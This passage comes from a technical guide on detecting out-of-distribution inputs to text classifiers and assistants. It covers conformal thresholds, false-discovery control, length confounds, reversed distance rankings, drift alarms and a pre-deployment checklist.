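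$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The proof is a counting argument. If a new ID text comes from the same source as the calibration texts, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top $n+1-k$ places, which has probability at most $\alpha$. With 19 texts and a 5% limit, the threshold is the highest calibration score, which a new ID text exceeds one time in twenty. With fewer than 19, no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. The guarantee holds even if the embeddings aren't Gaussian or the score separates ID from OOD text poorly.

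The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a team has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) note that a team with an unlucky set can reject too many ID inputs for as long as it uses that threshold. If the scores have no ties, the realised rejection rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $l$ and $n+1-l$, where $l=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor$. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this with more than 530,000 images of house numbers. Across 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, the realised rates varied as the Beta distribution predicts.

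*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the same distribution to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the rate within the limit with a stated probability. For a 5% limit, the table gives both thresholds, calculated from the Beta distribution.

| Calibration texts | Rank of the ordinary threshold | Realised rejection rate in the middle 90% of cases | Rank that keeps the rate within 5% with 90% confidence |
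|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96th | 2.0% to 8.9% | 99th |
| 1,000 | 951st | 3.9% to 6.2% | 960th |
| 3,000 | 2,851st | 4.4% to 5.7% | 2,866th |

With 3,000 texts, the size of CLINC150's validation set, requiring the extra confidence barely raises the threshold. With 100 texts, it raises the threshold to the second-highest score, so the detector will miss more OOD inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 texts are enough for most purposes.

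The limit also applies only to ID traffic as a whole. On CLINC150's test set, which has 30 queries per intent, 225 false rejections could block every query from seven intents. Checking each intent's rejection rate reveals this. One remedy is a separate threshold for each group of inputs, but each group then needs its own calibration texts. CLINC150 has 20 validation queries per intent, just above the minimum of 19. Grouping queries by predicted domain, with about 300 validation queries each, is more realistic.

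### Limiting the share of wrong rejections

A limit on the share of ID inputs rejected does not limit the share of rejections that are wrong. Bates and colleagues address the second quantity, whose expected value statisticians call the false discovery rate. Their method first turns each score $s$ into a conformal p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores}\ \geq s}{n+1}$$

A small p-value means that few ID texts look this unusual. For a batch of $m$ inputs, the team uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and reject the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, which could have invalidated the procedure, but Bates and colleagues prove that it still keeps the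 false discovery rate below $\alpha$ on average.

For the same 10,000 requests, suppose there are 3,000 calibration texts and at most 20% of rejections may be wrong. To reject 90 requests, the 90th-smallest p-value must be at most 0.0018, so no more than four calibration texts may score at least as high as that request. This is far stricter than a threshold at the 95th percentile. The calibration set also has to be large, because its size limits how small a p-value can be. With 3,000 texts the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,001, so the procedure rejects either no requests or at least 17.

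### What the guarantee leaves out

None of these guarantees covers how many OOD inputs the detector catches. A random number used as a score would satisfy the 5% limit and catch 5% of OOD inputs. In an example by Angelopoulos and Bates, a toxicity model with a 10% limit on flagging harmless comments caught 70% of toxic ones. That 70% was measured on one dataset, and the rate could be much lower for other toxic comments.

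*SCOPE*, published by Li and colleagues in June 2026, is built on this division. It computes an OOD score from the hidden state of a frozen language model at one layer and sets the threshold with ID calibration texts. The main score is a linear classifier trained to separate ID texts from a development set of OOD texts, which is also used to select the layer, so only the threshold is set without OOD data. Li and colleagues also applied the same procedure, with a 5% limit, to other scores, including Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROC and the share of test inputs rejected, both in percent.

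| Known texts | Test inputs | Mahalanobis | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | translation corpus | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI sentence pairs | 84 / 0 | 75 / 40 |
| CLINC150 travel | CLINC150 banking | 99 / 92 | 98 / 94 |
| 38 Banking77 intents | the other 39 intents | 70 / 18 | 45 / 4 |
| 38 Banking77 intents | paraphrases of supported requests | 100 / 100 | 60 / 13 |
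| SST-2 | more SST-2 reviews | 50 / 5 | 50 / 6 |

In the second row, Mahalanobis distance had the better AUROC but caught no OOD texts. This can happen when a few ID texts have extreme scores. If every OOD text scores above 84% of ID texts but below the top 5%, AUROC is 84% and no OOD text reaches the threshold. Newsgroup posts vary widely, so a few extreme scores are plausible. A test report should therefore include the share of OOD inputs caught at the threshold the team will use.

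Li and colleagues had a language model reword 500 banking requests without changing the intent, and Mahalanobis distance rejected all of them. For an assistant, each rejection is a false alarm. The 5% limit holds only if new ID texts come from the same source as the calibration texts, and the machine-written rewordings did not. Real customers' wording probably varies less uniformly than a paraphrasing model's, but a threshold set on texts from a few crowd workers could fail in the same way with real customers.

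Even without a shift, the linear classifier rejected between 1.1% and 8.6% of ID inputs across five datasets, against a target of 5% for each. Small calibration and test sets probably explain much of that spread. The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain, because its AUROC on Banking77 was 96% in the paper's comparison of detectors but 45% in the table above.

### Matching texts by length

A detector can get a high AUROC by responding to text length. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested for this on four tasks: detecting spam text messages, hateful tweets, toxic chatbot conversations and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules). In each task, the ordinary texts were ID and the others OOD. Spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as ordinary ones, and jailbreaks 3.3 times as long as harmless prompts.

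To match the ID and OOD texts by length, Saghir sorted all the test texts into up to ten bins by token count, then drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts at random from each bin that contained both. Saghir computed AUROC on all the selected texts together and averaged it over five random draws.

One score combined the spread of a text's token vectors with how far its representation moved between layers. Its AUROC fell from 91.9% to 53.0% on spam and from 83.6% to 45.5% on jailbreaks after texts were matched by length, so almost all of its apparent performance had come from length. But matching raised the AUROC of another score, based on how unevenly the distance from ID data changes across layers, from 52.8% to 80.5% on spam, presumably because differences in length had obscured a useful signal.

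Matching by length left only 30% of the spam test texts, so the matched figures apply only to messages of lengths that both classes share. If real OOD inputs are reliably longer than ID ones, length is a legitimate clue, and the unmatched figure is the better forecast. The matched figure estimates performance on OOD inputs of ordinary length. A team should report both figures and check that length alone has an AUROC near 50% on the matched texts, as it did in Saghir's test on comments from news sites.

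The right threshold also depends on text length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) studies detectors of machine-written text, which also need a threshold. A threshold set to flag 5% of 200-token human texts flagged only 1.0% of ten-token human texts, but it also caught fewer of the short machine-written texts. If an assistant receives both three-word commands and long complaints, its developers should check the rejection rate of held-out ID texts separately for each range of lengths. If the rates differ much, each range can have its own threshold.

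### Checking that the ranking is not reversed

A second problem remained on two of Saghir's tasks after matching. The main score was a Mahalanobis distance on nine features that describe how a text's representation changes from layer to layer, such as how much it turns between neighbouring layers. Saghir fitted it on 200 to 250 ID texts, with a single mean. Its AUROC on hateful tweets was 44.4%, with a 95% interval of 40.5% to 49.2%, so hateful tweets tended to look more normal than ordinary ones.

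A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same nine features on the same tweets, so the features were informative but the distance used them poorly. The contrast was similar on toxic conversations, where the classifier reached 65.6% and the distance 45.7%, though the interval for the distance included 50%. In two further tests, with the features and direction fixed beforehand, the distance reached 46.7% on toxic comments and 43.5% on ironic tweets.

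Standard embeddings can also perform poorly. On the toxic conversations, a nearest-neighbour score on the model's averaged final-layer embeddings reached only 30.2%, worse than the distance on Saghir's features.

### Why a tight group can look normal

The explanation starts from an identity for the mean squared distance of a group of texts. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the ID reference texts and $P$ the inverse of their covariance. If the group being tested has mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, then

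$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h-\mu)^\top P(h-\mu)\right]=(\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu)+\operatorname{tr}(PC).$$

The first term is the distance of the group's centre from the ID centre. The second measures how widely the group's members scatter around their own centre. An OOD group with a distant centre can still have small distances if its members lie close together.

In a one-dimensional example, suppose ID texts have mean 0 and variance 1, so their mean squared distance from 0 is 1. An OOD group has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, so its mean squared distance is 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5. Many ID texts lie farther from 0 than almost all OOD texts. If both groups are Gaussian, the AUROC is 41%.

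Saghir found this pattern in the hateful tweets. Their centre was farther away than that of the ordinary tweets, which added 0.4 to the mean squared distance, but their smaller spread subtracted 2.1. For spam, the centre and the spread both increased the mean squared distance, and the distance detected spam with an AUROC of 74.2%.

The problem could be worse in large embeddings, because the spread term grows with the number of dimensions. For RoBERTa-base, the spread term is about 768 for ordinary ID texts. If an OOD group's spread term is a tenth smaller, its centre would have to be almost nine standard deviations away to make up the difference of 77.

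To test the role of spread, Saghir moved the OOD points towards or away from their own centre until their spread matched that of the ID texts. AUROC rose from 44.4% to 54.5% on hateful tweets but fell from 74.2% to 63.6% on spam, where the OOD texts' wider spread had been helping detection. A deployed detector can't use this adjustment because it needs labels for the test texts. A larger average distance also doesn't guarantee that OOD texts will rank above ID texts. On toxic comments, the adjustment made the OOD texts' mean squared distance larger than that of the ID texts, yet AUROC was still only 48.8%.

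Saghir does not establish why some OOD groups are tightly clustered. One plausible reason is that "harmless text" is a very broad class, while toxic texts resemble each other. Intent classifiers are probably less at risk because their known classes are usually narrow and their OOD requests can be about anything. Teams should therefore look for a reversal in content moderation first.

### Energy, nearest neighbours and a small frozen model

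Saghir also compared an energy score with the nearest-neighbour score on length-matched texts, using the frozen model Qwen3-0.6B. This energy score is the vocabulary version, averaged over all positions in the text, rather than the class-based score of a fine-tuned classifier. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| ID texts | OOD texts | Energy | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, world | AG News, sports | 65.8 | 92.4 |
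| text messages | spam | 33.8 | 92.5 |
| harmless prompts | jailbreaks | 77.5 | 68.4 |
| harmless conversations | toxic conversations | 60.7 | 33.6 |
| ordinary tweets | hateful tweets | 52.0 | 53.0 |

Nearest neighbours did clearly better on news topics and spam, but energy did better on jailbreaks and toxic conversations. Each score ranked OOD and in-distribution text the wrong way round on one task, so a good result on one kind of OOD text is no evidence that the score will rank another kind correctly.

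The spam row also casts doubt on an earlier result. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues scored spam messages by the likelihood of the whole text, which falls as a text gets longer, and got an AUROC of 96%. When Saghir averaged the log-likelihood per token and matched the lengths, the AUROC was 30%. The two studies used different models, and only Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on ordinary messages, but length probably explains a good part of the difference.

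The frozen model detected unsupported intents poorly. The distance on the nine trajectory features reached only 50.4% on CLINC150 and 52.9% on held-out Banking77 intents. The nearest-neighbour score reached 66.8% and 57.3%, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa of Lin and Gu reached 97.5% and 92.7%. The gap between these last two probably exaggerates the disadvantage of freezing. Saghir used at most 500 reference texts, or about three for each CLINC150 intent, and measured the distance to ten neighbours, so most of those neighbours must belong to other intents. Even so, the results give a team good reason to test a small frozen generative model before relying on it to detect unsupported intents.

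These experiments were limited to models with between 360 million and 4 billion parameters, and most of the analysis concerns the nine features, which Saghir selected using labelled examples from the first four tasks. In ten further evaluations, five AUROCs were clearly above 50%, five were inconclusive, and none showed another significant reversal. Reversed rankings are therefore probably uncommon outside moderation, but they are still a risk to test for.

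### When the traffic changes

A threshold is valid only while ID traffic resembles the calibration texts. New customers, a new product or a new app layout can change how people word the same request. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest recalibrating on a rolling window of recent scores, or giving older scores less weight. If each score counts 1% less than the next newer one, the effective sample size is about 200 texts. (Their printed formula for effective sample size is missing a square on the numerator; as printed, it gives 1 for any rolling window.) With so few texts, the actual rejection rate can easily miss its target by one or two percentage points. Faster adaptation shrinks the effective sample further and makes the threshold noisier.

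Recent traffic also contains OOD inputs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies this problem. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration texts are OOD and all 30 score higher than every ID text. The threshold, which is the 951st-lowest score, then has only 19 ID texts above it, so the detector rejects 2% of ID inputs instead of 5%. If 60 are OOD, the threshold is itself an OOD score, and the detector accepts 11 of those 60. People should therefore label the calibration texts, or at least the highest-scoring ones. Deleting the high scores without labeling them would also remove unusual ID texts and set the threshold too low.

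*SCOPE* includes a running test that can serve as an alarm. It starts at 1 and changes with every input:

$$E_t=E_{t-1}\times\begin{cases}p_1/\varepsilon & \text{if the detector rejects the input}\\ (1-p_1)/(1-\varepsilon) & \text{if it accepts the input}\end{cases}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the normal rejection rate and $p_1$ is a higher rate chosen in advance. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $p_1 = 30\%$, each rejection multiplies $E_t$ by 6 and each acceptance multiplies it by 0.74. If the true rejection rate stays at or below 5%, the probability that $E_t$ *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the team checks it. If the rate rises to 20%, $E_t$ reaches 100 after about 40 inputs.

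With these settings, the value tends to grow only when the detector rejects more than about 15% of inputs. Setting $p_1$ to 10% lowers that point to about 7%. Traffic with 1% OOD inputs has a rejection rate of 5.9%, and a small calibration set can push it higher, so $\varepsilon$ should be an upper estimate of the rejection rate on normal traffic. An alarm can mean either that more unsupported requests are arriving or that customers have started to word supported ones differently, and somebody has to read the rejected inputs to find out which.

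### A checklist before deployment

1. Fix the score, its direction, the encoder and the threshold rule before looking at any OOD test scores. Flipping a score turns an AUROC of 44% into 56%, so choosing the direction on the test set makes every score look at least as good as chance. If labelled OOD examples are available for choosing it, keep them separate from the test set and report that the detector used them.

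2. Hold out some classes that resemble the known ones, as Zhang and colleagues did with banking intents, and remove them from *every* fitting step. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark of scanned documents that treated memos as OOD but left them in the fitting data. One detector's AUROC fell to 33%, because the memos looked more familiar than new ID documents.

3. Test several kinds of shift and report each one separately. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for building text classifiers, uses four groups: held-out intents from the same category, intents from other categories, texts from another dataset, and gibberish. Add reworded supported requests, counted as ID. An average over all of them would let easy gibberish hide failures on similar intents.

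4. Repeat the test with different splits and random seeds. When Saghir redrew the data 100 times, AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.1 points. On image benchmarks, Novello and colleagues found that allowing for the finite ID test set, with 99% confidence, lowered AUROC by roughly one to two points. Many published gains are smaller than that. Compare two detectors on the same splits.

5. Measure AUROC with and without length matching, the share of OOD inputs caught at the chosen threshold, and the ID rejection rate for each intent. Read the highest-scoring ID texts and the lowest-scoring OOD texts, since some of them will be labelling errors.

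6. Refit the means and covariance when the supported intents change or ID traffic drifts, and recalibrate after every refit. A new encoder, another round of fine-tuning or a compressed version of the same model also calls for both. Keep a fixed set of labelled ID and OOD texts outside all of this, and run the new detector on it before replacing the old one.
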